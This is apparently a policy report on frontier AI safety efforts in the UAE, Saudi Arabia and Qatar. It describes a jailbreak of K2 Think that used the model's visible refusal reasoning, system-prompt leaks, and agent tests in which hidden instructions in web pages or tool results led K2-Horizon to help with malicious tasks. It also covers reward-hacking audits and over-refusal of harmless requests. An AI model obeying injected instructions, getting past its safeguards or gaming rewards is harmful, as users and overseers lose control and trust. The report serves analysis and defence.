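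A common rule of thumb for estimating the computing power used in training is six operations per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By this rule, the 32-billion-weight model took the most, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in its main training run. The largest model took less because it uses only about 23 billion of its weights for each token and trained on less text. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and all six models are well below that threshold. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, because good data can partly make up for having less of it. The K2 Team also trained on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

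AI is only one of TII's fields, and the institute has separate centres for cryptography, quantum computing, robotics and directed energy, among others. Its Secure Systems Research Center works on "zero-trust security for autonomous systems", according to a TII brochure (2024).

TII's language models have become much smaller. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights. The later Falcon-H1 family ranges from 500 million to 34 billion, and some of the Falcon-H1-Tiny models have only 90 million, Khaleej Times reports. Faisal Al Bannai, whose council oversees TII, said that 70 or 80 per cent of what businesses need does not require an extremely large model. TII has also worked on speed. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) describes a reasoning model with 7.6 billion weights that produced text 20 to 100 per cent faster than Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model of similar size, when generating long answers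 to many requests at once.

TII's move to small models probably reduces the risk from Falcon, whatever the reason for it. A small model usually knows less biology and is worse at carrying out a long cyberattack. It can also run on an ordinary computer where nobody is monitoring it, but that matters less if the model can't do much harm.

This section draws mainly on technical reports on K2 and Falcon models, two sets of test questions and TII's announcements about security. These sources can show what the institutes build and test for, but they are not a random sample of either institute's papers, so they can't show what share of the institutes' research concerns frontier risk.

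### Refusal and content safety

MBZUAI researchers helped write Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse. Developers elsewhere have used it to test their models. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2025), by Ashraf, Wang and colleagues at MBZUAI, presents 5,799 questions suited to the Arab world. Some are direct attacks, some hide their purpose, and others are harmless but contain sensitive words. The researchers judged the answers from both a government's and an opposition's point of view, which was sensible because the two would often disagree about whether a political answer is harmful.

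The K2 Team tested each K2-Horizon model on 16,458 English questions from 88 sets, using up to 200 from each set. An OpenAI model graded the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect. On general harmful requests, the largest K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 and the smallest 0.873. The largest got full marks on the Do-Not-Answer set, so that set is no longer much use for testing it.

Overall, K2-Horizon scored the same as its predecessor, K2-V2, at 0.901. K2-V2 was better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), scoring 0.967 against K2-Horizon's 0.918. K2-Horizon refused fewer harmless requests and was more truthful, but it still refused about half of the questions in two sets of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. This trade-off matters because people may stop using a model that refuses too much, or switch to one with weaker safeguards.

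The team also ran four tests specific to the UAE. One consists of harmful requests about government bodies, members of the royal families, charities and critical infrastructure. K2-Horizon refused 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 96 per cent for two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This single score combines refusals relevant to severe risk, such as refusing to help someone attack a power station, with refusals that mostly protect a ruler's reputation, such as refusing to insult him. Another test uses leading questions on controversial subjects, and K2-Horizon declined to answer 12 per cent of those.

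None of these scores shows how much K2-Horizon knows or can do once someone with the weights has trained its refusals away.

### Attacks on models and agents

MBZUAI's developers have been fairly open about their models' weaknesses. *K2-Think* (2025) reports how the K2 Think model performed on 100 cases from each of several public tests. The model was nearly perfect on four of seven tests of high-risk content but worse at recognising cyber and physical dangers. It sometimes revealed its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) or helped to plan a cyberattack.

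Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI, a security company, found another weakness in K2 Think within hours of its release in September 2025, Dark Reading reported. The model shows users its reasoning, including why it has refused a request, and he got past its safeguards by using those explanations to improve his next attempt. Its developers had presented the visible reasoning as a form of transparency, and it also helps researchers understand why the model refuses requests.

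The next model had similar trouble. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that more than half of the tests on which the model scored below 0.8 were jailbreaks, and that no model, open or closed, was completely robust. K2-V2 was also so cautious that it scored only 0.11 on one set of harmless requests.

The most worrying results come from K2-Horizon's tests as an agent. The K2 Team gave the largest model 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones in which it could browse the web, run code or change files. Each task ran in a disposable sandbox with no internet connection except to the model. Judges then read the full record of each task to see whether the model had given usable help, even if it had first refused.

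| Result (per cent) | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no usable help: direct malicious requests (194 tasks) | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| Gave no usable help: instructions hidden in a web page, file or tool result (40 tasks) | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Gave no usable help: all malicious tasks (254) | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Completed harmless tasks (57) | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

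K2-Horizon gave usable help with 106 of the 254 malicious tasks. It did worst when the user made an innocent request but an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the model read. It gave usable help in 25 of those 40 cases and fully refused in one. The team concluded that the model recognizes attacks by their vocabulary and often misses harmful actions described in ordinary words. All the other models also struggled with hidden instructions, but GLM-5.2 did clearly better overall, so developers can reduce the problem.

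The K2 Team concluded from these results that "unattended or broad-authority agentic use is not supported" for any of the six models, and recommended that a person approve important actions. This is good advice for the UAE, which plans to move half of its government to agents. But MBZUAI cannot enforce it, because the models' Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone run them as unattended agents.

TII is working on the same problem from outside the model. Its AgentGuard is a set of filters and "circuit breakers" meant to stop AI agents from doing things they shouldn't. Al Bannai described it at the conference where he called for independent tests of frontier models, according to Khaleej Times. A filter of this kind can check a step, such as deleting a file or sending money, before it takes effect, so it might catch a harmful action that K2-Horizon had missed. But it would also need to determine whether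 the user had authorised the step, which K2-Horizon often gets wrong.

AgentGuard was still in development in October 2026, and Al Bannai gave no test results. It would mainly protect organisations that choose to install it, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer has no reason to install it.

At the same conference, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said that an agent nobody can monitor in real time is "a malware that got access to your machine". She also asked for every agent to have a clear identity and limits on what it can access and run, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026). TII has a nearby customer for such controls in Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which is securing more than 50 government entities against attacks on their agents.

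TII also helped found TRACE, an open standard for proving what an AI system has done. When an organisation runs a model in its own data centre, outsiders can't be sure that it is running the approved model under the approved rules. With TRACE, the hardware produces a tamper-evident record of what ran, which policies applied, what data was involved and which tools an agent used. The other founders are the chipmakers AMD and Intel and the security company OPAQUE, according to WAM's *TII joins TRACE as founding collaborator to advance sovereign AI trust* (2026). TII contributes cryptography and will try out the standard in its own systems.

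TRACE may be more useful for frontier safety than anything else TII has announced. A regulator could use its records of what ran to check that a company was running the version of a model that had passed its safety tests, without having to trust the company. Governments would need something similar to enforce an agreement on advanced AI. But the records cannot show whether the model was dangerous, and an operator with something to hide may not use the standard. Nvidia, whose chips are meant to fill the Abu Dhabi campus, is not among TRACE's founders.

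Records like these need to stay trustworthy for years, so TII is also working on cryptography that future quantum computers could not break. It contributed this protection to OPAQUE's commercial platform in June 2026, according to Zawya's *TII founding partner of a new global standard* (2026). TII's cryptographic libraries are part of the UAE's national move to quantum-safe systems, according to Zawya's *CSC signs agreement with VentureOne to deploy advanced cybersecurity solutions including EQKD*. This is serious security research with practical uses, but it would be much the same if frontier AI did not exist.

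### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

The safety tests included 88 sets of chat questions and 311 agent tasks. The K2 Team says they did not cover deception, persuasion, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or "other frontier risks".

A basic biological test would not have been difficult for this team. Testers can retrain a copy of the model so that it no longer refuses, ask it hard laboratory questions from existing public sets, and compare its answers with those of experts. A stronger test, in which beginners attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model, takes months and needs biologists. The team had the staff and equipment for the basic test, so it probably left that test out because it had other priorities.

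K2-Horizon's weakness in expert-level science is only partly reassuring about biological risk, because a beginner may need reliable explanations of known methods more than original science. Its strength in coding makes cyberattacks the more urgent concern. The team tested cyber refusals, and the model scored 0.760 on a set of requests for help with attacks, one of its weakest results. But that score does not measure the model's ability to break into well-defended systems.

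The team came closest to testing for loss of control when it audited the models for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the developer wanted. Reward hacking makes a model harder to oversee because its test results no longer show what it will do. The audit is useful but does not replace tests of whether a model can copy itself, hide its intentions or evade monitoring.

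The safety tests also came late in development. The team describes them as a check on the finished model, and its conclusions concern how people should use the models. It set no score at which it would have withheld the weights. G42's framework has this weakness too, but it at least lists the dangers that should lead to a decision. MBZUAI was not among the sixteen companies that promised frameworks in Seoul, so the commitments that G42 and TII made do not cover its largest model.

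Without the framework TII promised in Seoul, it is unclear which abilities the institute checks before releasing a Falcon model, or what results would lead it to withhold one. This uncertainty matters less for a model with 7.6 billion parameters than it would for a successor to Falcon 180B.

Falcon has been useful for studying how models work internally. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examined Falcon-H1-0.5B, which processes text in two ways in parallel. The researchers switched off one component at a time in each of its 36 layers to find out how much the model relied on it. They tested 84 variations and ran the same kind of experiment on two Chinese models. The models were small enough for others to repeat the work on a single graphics chip.

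Methods like this might eventually help find the parts of a model responsible for deception or dangerous knowledge. But this study was about performance and efficiency, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold for larger models.

### Are open weights safer?

MBZUAI releases much more than most developers of open-weight models. Along with K2-Horizon, the K2 Team released 380 checkpoints (saved copies of the models at different points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. The team argues that this lets others reproduce the work and study how each ingredient affects the model.

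The safety case for releasing a model's training data and checkpoints is quite strong. A researcher could search the data for instructions on growing pathogens, or compare checkpoints to find out when the model began to deceive its testers and then look for the data that caused it. Nobody outside OpenAI can do either with OpenAI's models. Outsiders also depend less on the developers' own account when they can check it, which is valuable in a country where the state owns the laboratory.

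The main argument against open release is that it cannot be undone. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI made this case in 2023 about highly capable models in general, not the UAE's specifically. They thought open release had been good for most software and most AI so far, but that some future models could be too dangerous to release openly.

K2-Horizon's extra openness adds one risk, because its 380 checkpoints come from every stage of training, including stages before the team did most of its work on the models' final behaviour. An attacker may not need to remove the refusals, because he can download a version that hadn't fully learned them. The safety scores cover only the finished models.

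Withholding K2-Horizon would probably achieve little for now, because an attacker could use similar models from China and the United States that are already free to download. But if every developer justifies its next release by pointing to what others have already released, the most capable open-weight models will keep getting more dangerous without anyone having decided that they should. MBZUAI has also published much of the recipe for building the model, which could help others build stronger ones.

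Both sides would probably agree that openness is fine for a weak model and reckless for one that can help a beginner make a pandemic virus. They disagree about when a model becomes too dangerous to release, and developers can tell whether a model has reached that point only by testing what it can do. The case for releasing K2-Horizon therefore depends partly on tests the team left out. Outsiders can now run those tests, but the weights are already available to everyone.

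### The Responsible AI Future Foundation

MBZUAI is also research partner to the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which G42 and Microsoft launched in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The foundation is based in Abu Dhabi and aims to promote good practice in the Middle East and the Global South.

Research is one of the two main areas of the Responsible AI Foundation, and it includes developing methods for AI safety, according to Gulf Today's *G42 Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation in the Middle East* (2025). *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* (Rose, 2025) reports that the foundation was also to employ 15 research professors from MBZUAI and write guidance for energy, finance and health. The founders chose those industries because they are priorities for the UAE. A bank or hospital needs guidance mostly on privacy, bias and errors, though 15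 professors could do a great deal of work on frontier risk if that were their subject.

The G42 company Inception leads the foundation's programme, so the foundation is not very independent of the companies it might criticise. This arrangement could work well for writing practical guidance, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether a G42 model was safe to release.

### What the institutes' leaders say

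Xing called the foundation "a transformative step" towards AI that addresses social challenges and meets ethical standards, according to w.media's *G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation*. As in his comments on the MIT programme, he used the language of AI ethics and didn't mention extinction or loss of control. People rarely discuss extinction when they announce a partnership, so the omission is little evidence of his views on existential risk.

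Aaraj comes closer to frontier risk when she compares an unmonitored agent to malware. But malware usually serves a human attacker, and the remedies she proposes, which are identities, access limits and monitoring, are standard computer security. They would also help against an AI pursuing its own aims, at least until it became good enough at hacking to get around them.

She also said, when TII joined TRACE, that "evidence that cannot be independently verified is not evidence," according to WAM. That standard could apply to both institutes. MBZUAI comes close to meeting it for K2-Horizon, because anyone can download the models and repeat most of the published tests. TII could meet it by publishing the results of an outside test of Falcon.

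Al Bannai was more fatalistic and expects the AI race to continue at full speed. "The genie is out of the box," he said in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times.

### Local AI safety groups

Outside these institutes, the UAE has a small community of people interested in AI safety. The main group, AI Safety UAE, holds monthly meetings in Dubai for people who work on AI safety or seriously intend to. It covers technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended), governance and policy.

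The group's events range well beyond catastrophic risk. One meetup was about compute governance, which means reducing the dangers of AI by monitoring and controlling the chips it runs on. The subject is relevant to the UAE because the country has so many of these chips. AI Safety UAE (2026) held another meetup for parents on protecting children who use AI. An evening of talks drew 167 people, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Talks*. AI Safety UAE's *Literacy Working Group* describes a free eight-week course the group has run on AI risk, alignment and governance for up to ten people.

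In July 2026 the group held a joint session with a government body on using AI agents safely (Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, *Scaling AI Agents Safely*, 2026). The session focused on the official target of running half of federal services on agents. Meetings like this give safety advocates a chance to talk to officials, although here they were invited to discuss how to reach the target safely, not whether the target was wise.

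K2-Horizon's models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters run on consumer hardware, so even a few volunteers could test them for dangerous knowledge at home. An earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety in the United Arab Emirates*, called the region's universities a possible "launchpad" for people who wanted to work on AI safety, but described their research culture as weaker than in Western countries. That judgement still seems about right for frontier safety, though MBZUAI's output since then has made it look dated for AI in general.

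The most ambitious local proposal is *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), a policy school in Dubai. It calls for a national AI safety institute that would research the security of advanced AI, develop ways to verify safety and work with other countries. The paper argues that the institute would reduce risks as AI becomes more capable. It would also protect the UAE's investments, help meet American security requirements and make the country a centre for international standards.

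An institute like this could run the tests missing from K2-Horizon on the next model before its weights become public. If the federal government owned it, it would also be somewhat separate from MBZUAI and TII, which both belong to Abu Dhabi. But it could delay a dangerous release only if the government gave it early access to the models and the power to block a release.

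## How have Saudi Arabia and Qatar approached the same risks?

Saudi Arabia has written a lot of AI policy, mostly about ethics, and Qatar appears to have written less. No Saudi or Qatari company was among the sixteen that promised a frontier safety framework in Seoul. Saudi Arabia came closest to addressing frontier risks in 2026, when its data and AI authority, SDAIA, published a national risk framework that covers large language models, cyberattacks and loss of human control. But the framework has no rules for testing models, and its scoring system can rate a catastrophe as a medium risk.

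### Ethics principles and guidance

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) first published AI ethics principles in August 2022, four months before the UAE issued its own, according to the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024). SDAIA revised them in September 2023, and the seven current principles are fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. They apply to everyone who designs, uses or is affected by an AI system in Saudi Arabia. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* gives the example of a safety failure in which a self-driving car fails to recognise a living thing.

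The 2023 version also sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. According to Lexis Middle East's *Saudi Arabia* (2023), high-risk systems must go through conformity assessments, and systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people's safety, livelihood or rights are not allowed. GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* adds that nobody may develop a system in the "unacceptable risk" tier, and gives the exploitation of children and threats to the safety of lives as examples.

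Taken literally, this is stricter than anything in G42's framework. A model that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent threatens lives, so no Saudi company could build it. But the company would find out that the model could do this only by testing it, usually after training. Tiers like these also work best for a system with one purpose, such as screening job applicants, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The European Union had the same problem with its AI Act and added separate rules for general-purpose models.

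The ban has no legal force either. Saudi Arabia has no AI law and has not announced a plan to pass one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The country relies on guidelines, and the Cabinet has asked SDAIA to monitor whether people follow them, as JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* explains. SDAIA could probably still influence Humain, the national AI company, because the crown prince controls SDAIA and chairs Humain, but for the same reason it would be hard for SDAIA to stop something he wanted Humain to do.

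In January 2024 SDAIA published two guides to generative AI on consecutive days, one for government and one for the public (DataGuidance, *SDAIA publishes guidelines on generative AI for Government and general public*). The government guide was meant to help agencies use the tools safely, according to Arab News' *Saudi data chiefs issue new guidelines on safe use of generative AI* (2024). CMS lists the themes as transparency, accountability, privacy, human oversight and risk management. These are helpful to an official deciding whether to paste a citizen's file into a chatbot, but much less so to a developer deciding whether a model can provide too much information about viruses to be released.

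SDAIA described the harms it had in mind more fully in *AI Ethics* (2024), an Arabic guide for executives. They include job losses, income inequality, biased decisions, and the loss of social skills through overreliance on AI. SDAIA also warns about carbon emissions, citing a finding that training one language model can emit as much as making and using five cars. It says companies that ignore ethics risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation. All of these problems can come from AI systems far less capable than frontier models.

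Other guidance is narrower. SDAIA has updated its advice on deepfakes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Fresh Guidelines to Regulate Deepfakes*. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* has sections on agentic AI and on threats to AI systems, and better security could make a model's weights harder to steal.

### How a catastrophe can score "medium"

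The national risk framework is much more specific than the ethics principles. SDAIA published it in April 2026 for every government body and private organisation in the country, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. It covers general-purpose models and includes advice for developers as well as operators, so it applies to Humain.

Organisations sort their risks into seven groups. One covers harmful use, including cyberattacks, and another includes loss of human control. A third covers unintended behaviour by AI systems and the risks of several systems working together. SDAIA also recognises that large models can show unexpected new abilities, which is one of the main reasons frontier developers test for dangerous capabilities.

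The groups closely match the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at MIT released in 2024. In its summary of SDAIA's framework, Gowling WLG lists disinformation, spying, fraud and cyberattacks under malicious use. MIT's domain on malicious use also covers weapons development and mass harm. Gowling WLG doesn't mention weapons, so either SDAIA left them out or the law firm did.

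The framework may also exist in more than one version. Gowling WLG describes five phases of risk management, while Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches national AI risk framework* describes four. The US government's International Trade Administration, in *Saudi Arabia ICT*, calls the framework a draft. The Saudi newspaper Okaz lists different types of risk, starting with privacy, cybersecurity, fairness, reliability and transparency. If that list comes from a later version, misuse and loss of control may no longer have their own headings.

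In the version Gowling WLG describes, organisations rate each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 4, then multiply the two ratings. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 200 chance each year that its model will help someone release a nerve agent in a city. Anything below 1 per cent a year gets the lowest likelihood rating, so even with the highest impact rating the risk scores 4, which counts as medium. A chatbot that is almost certain to misspell people's names, with little harm done, also scores 4.

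At a 5 per cent chance a year, the nerve-agent risk would score 8, which is high. It would reach the top class, also called catastrophic, only if the company thought the attack at least 50 per cent likely within the year. SDAIA's worked example is a language model that helps civil servants write memos and reports, with a person checking everything. All eight risks in that example are medium too.

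Many organisations use grids like this, and they work well enough for common faults. They badly understate rare disasters, because the worst impact counts for only four times as much as the mildest, however many people die. The Saudi framework also classes a large leak of sensitive data as "catastrophic", so the word covers much more than it did in the Bletchley Declaration. An organisation may stop a system that poses a medium risk, or accept the risk if it falls within agreed limits.

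The framework has no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. A Saudi developer could therefore follow all the phases, record biological misuse as a rare event, and release the model without testing it on biology. The framework could still help an engineer who wanted to run such a test, because it gives her an official reason to raise the risk and a form for recording it.

### The Riyadh Charter

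SDAIA has also tried to lead on AI ethics abroad, mainly through its Global AI Summit in Riyadh, first held in 2020. The organisers' press release for the third summit, AAP's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action*, called on governments to make sure AI develops for the good of humanity. It also described Saudi Arabia as positioning itself as a global leader in AI.

That summit's main product, in September 2024, was the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World. SDAIA and ICESCO wanted it to promote inclusive and sustainable development and AI in line with Islamic values, according to ICESCO (2024). Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reports that all 53 ICESCO members approved it in Tunisia the following March. The members include the UAE and Qatar, so Qatar has endorsed the charter even though the country is absent from all four international summit declarations.

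ICESCO planned the charter around its own fields of education, science and culture. In its background paper, ICESCO asks when using AI and virtual reality to produce, pass on and share knowledge is ethical. It criticizes existing charters for ignoring local cultures, staying too abstract and failing to separate public from commercial uses. A charter could address all of these issues without considering whether a model might escape human control.

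The first item on ICESCO's list of models for the charter, the Asilomar AI Principles, does address such risks. Researchers drew up the principles at a conference in California in 2017, and one principle calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI. ICESCO credits the conference with helping to speed up the debate on AI ethics, but the concerns in its background paper are mostly culture, access and misuse. The paper also includes a commitment to anticipate AI's long-term effects on the region, which could cover catastrophic risks.

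A religious charter could still matter for catastrophic risk. The duty not to cause harm is important in Islamic law, and jurists could apply it to a developer who releases a dangerous model. In May 2025 ICESCO's director general presented the charter in Doha to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists, at a session on rulings, controls and ethics for AI (ICESCO, 2025). A ruling from a body like this might persuade people who would ignore a safety institute in London or Washington.

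Most of the work since then has been on adoption. In December 2025, SDAIA and ICESCO agreed to put the charter into practice across the member states (ICESCO, 2025). Zawya's *SDAIA, ICESCO to activate Riyadh Charter on AI across 53 member states* describes the aim as a single ethical framework that also encourages innovation. Later, in Baku, ICESCO launched an AI index for the Islamic world, which Leaders MENA describes as a result of the charter. ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) runs to nine journal pages, so it could hardly be as detailed as a frontier safety framework.

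Riyadh also has an International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics, with links to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia's Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics* presents the centre and the charter as results of Saudi efforts to promote UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Countries adopted that recommendation in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. It advises against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI systems, which is close to what Al Olama asked for on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't cover dangerous abilities in frontier models. The centre could study those abilities, since its remit includes research as well as ethics.

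### Foreign law in Saudi data centres

The only draft law with "AI" in its name, Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law, is about hosting data. The Saudi communications regulator issued the draft on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). The law would let foreign governments and companies keep data on Saudi soil under their own countries' laws, in "data embassies". It is meant to attract foreign investment in data centres, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. CMS reports that the draft has not become law.

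O'Connell notes in *KSA* that Saudi Arabia's draft AI law mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies". Foreign users are to develop and adopt these technologies for peaceful purposes, according to Yates in *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*. That wording might exclude a government that wanted to design weapons in Riyadh, but it would not exclude a company with peaceful aims whose model helps someone else design them.

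The draft could still affect frontier safety by changing who may inspect a data centre. If an American laboratory ran its best model in a data embassy, Saudi officials might have little power to examine what the model was doing. American officials would have more formal authority but would be far from the site. But the arrangement could protect the model's weights from the host government, a concern for any laboratory that puts them abroad.

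### Humain and ALLaM

The Public Investment Fund launched Humain in May 2025, a year after the Seoul summit, so the company could not have been among the original sixteen signatories. It could have signed later, as Nvidia and the American start-up Magic did. Humain is not on METR's 2025 list of twelve companies with published frontier safety policies.

Humain took over the ALLaM models from SDAIA and runs the version with 34 billion weights as a closed chat service. *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model* (Ismail, 2025) describes it as having "cultural and political safeguards tailored for the region". Cultural safeguards can make a chatbot much more useful to Saudi families and schools, but political ones may mostly protect the government from criticism. Neither kind would show whether ALLaM can help with a cyberattack.

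Ismail also reports that a team of 40 researchers with PhDs built ALLaM, using proprietary data that Humain says it will never publish. Outsiders therefore can't search the data for dangerous material, although they can search K2-Horizon's. They can test the closed version of ALLaM only by asking it questions.

Anyone can also download a small ALLaM model with 7 billion weights. Its page, *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*, warns that trials cannot cover every possible use and that those who build on the model "must conduct thorough safety evaluations". This is partly reasonable, because a hospital knows better than Humain how its doctors will use a chatbot. But a hospital can't be expected to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and someone who wants it for an attack won't test it for safety. The published scores for ALLaM mostly measure how useful it is, through tests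 of knowledge, reasoning and Arabic.

ALLaM is probably not very dangerous. Its largest public version has less than a tenth as many weights as the largest K2-Horizon model, and much stronger models are free to download elsewhere. Humain, like G42, is more likely to face catastrophic risk from hosting other companies' models than from building its own. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, which does have a published safety policy. Humain has needed a safety framework for ALLaM less urgently than xAI needs one for Grok, but publishing a short report of tests on ALLaM would have given it practice with little effort.

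### KAUST and Jürgen Schmidhuber

Researchers at Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) have done some research relevant to controlling AI agents. In 2023 they built CAMEL, in which two language models take on roles, such as a programmer and a stock trader, and complete a task by talking to each other. The models sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in loops, so even two cooperative agents could drift from what a person had asked for.

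A later method from KAUST and Meta, Agent-as-a-Judge, uses one agent to check another's work step by step. On 55 programming tasks, its judgments matched those of human reviewers more often than a single language model's did. Methods like this could help people oversee more agents than they can watch themselves, as the UAE's control tower is supposed to do. The researchers developed Agent-as-a-Judge mainly to measure agents' performance rather than to catch agents that were hiding something.

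Other work at KAUST advances the abilities that worry safety researchers. In 2025 its researchers built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. It chooses which version to develop further based partly on how well that version's descendants perform. The experiments used ordinary coding tests and posed little danger, but a much stronger system of this kind could gain abilities faster than anyone could check them.

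Jürgen Schmidhuber, who took part in that work, has led the university's AI initiative since 2021. He is best known for long short-term memory, a type of neural network that he and Sepp Hochreiter developed in the 1990s and that companies later used for speech recognition and translation. He is also a prominent sceptic of warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

In interviews in 2023 he argued that most AI research aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier. He accepted that criminals will use AI too, but said others can use the same tools against them. He thought people should fear hydrogen bombs more than AI, because the bombs could already destroy civilisation. He also saw no way to stop AI research, because countries and companies are competing.

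His comparison with hydrogen bombs is partly fair, but the world can face both dangers at once, and an AI that helped someone attack a nuclear command system would combine them. The argument about defence is weaker for biology. One person can release a virus, while defenders have to detect it, make a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. A good AI may speed up vaccine development, but it can't do much to shorten the months of manufacturing and delivery.

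Schmidhuber has expected for decades that machines will become far cleverer than people. He thinks they will mostly lose interest in humans and move into space, where there is more energy and material. He disagrees with people like Bengio about what such machines will want. Indifference would not be much protection, because people are mostly indifferent to ants and still pour concrete over their nests. Schmidhuber could answer that machines with the whole solar system available would have little reason to compete for the Earth, but nobody knows how to test that in advance.

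His views do not bind KAUST or the Saudi government, whose minister at Bletchley accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm. But they may affect what KAUST students choose to study, and Saudi officials who would prefer to concentrate on growth can cite him as a respected expert.

### Qatar

Qatar published its national AI strategy in 2019, with help from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI). The strategy has six parts: education, access to data, employment, business, research and ethics. It predates the models that made governments worry about biological weapons. ICESCO, which dates the strategy to January 2023, lists it among national documents on AI but advises treating such strategies as "primarily industrial and economic development plans".

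Qatar issued more practical rules in 2024. Its National Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on adopting AI securely, and its central bank issued guidelines for the financial companies it licenses. A bank regulator can require lenders to explain why their AI refused a loan, and can punish those that don't. But neither body regulates the release of general-purpose models.

QCRI released the first Fanar models in December 2024. It trained a model with 7 billion weights from scratch and built another, with 9 billion, on Google's open-weight Gemma. Starting from Gemma gave QCRI a capable model cheaply, but like any adapted model, it needs its own safety tests.

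The institute has also developed FanarGuard, a filter that scores answers in Arabic and English for harmlessness and for how well they fit Arab culture. Separate scores are useful because an answer's politeness doesn't show whether it is dangerous. QCRI has worked for years on detecting propaganda and false news. This is good research on content safety, though an attacker who has downloaded Fanar can run it without the filter.

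Qatar's state AI company, Qai, is newer than Humain. The Qatar Investment Authority announced it in December 2025, and Qai soon agreed a $20 billion joint venture with Brookfield, a Canadian investor, to build AI infrastructure. Like Humain, Qai was founded too late to sign the Seoul commitments. METR compiled its list around the time Qai started, so we can infer very little from the company's absence.

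Qatari officials have mostly discussed AI in terms of ethics and development. The prime minister was patron of the meeting of Islamic jurists at which ICESCO presented the Riyadh Charter, and the communications minister launched the Global Alliance for AI Ethics in Geneva in 2026. Qatar did not sign the declarations that name severe AI risks, so its public position on those risks is less clear than the Saudi or Emirati one. Qatar often mediates between hostile governments, and its diplomats may have discussed the risks in private.

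### Comparing the three states

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that made the Seoul promises | G42 and TII | None | None |
| Company framework on METR's list | G42 | None | None |
| Main ethics texts | Guidelines of 2022; charter of 2024 | SDAIA principles of 2022 and 2023; Riyadh Charter | National strategy; Riyadh Charter |
| Closest domestic measure to frontier risk | Control tower for federal AI agents | National risk framework of 2026 | Cybersecurity guidelines; Fanar's filters |

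The UAE is ahead on frontier commitments because of one company. The country's national charter is about as general as the Saudi principles, and its stated objectives include improving the UAE's global standing. Saudi Arabia is arguably ahead on national policy, since its risk framework covers private companies, while the UAE's control tower covers only federal agents. Qatar has fewer frontier commitments and less national policy than either country.

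One possible explanation is that Saudi Arabia and Qatar started building models later. Abu Dhabi's TII already had one of the world's best open-weight models in 2023. SDAIA was working on ALLaM by then, but SDAIA was a government authority and the Seoul commitments were for companies. This explains who signed in May 2024 better than what happened afterwards. Humain has had more than a year to write a framework, which took G42 about nine months. TII missed the deadline even though it had started early and signed.

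Foreign partners seem to matter more. Microsoft, which has written its own frontier safety policy, invested in G42 in April 2024, five weeks before the Seoul summit, under an agreement that covered responsible AI. But Humain's partners xAI, Nvidia and Amazon also have such policies, so having a partner with one is not enough. The terms of the partnership probably make the difference, and most of Humain's are not public.

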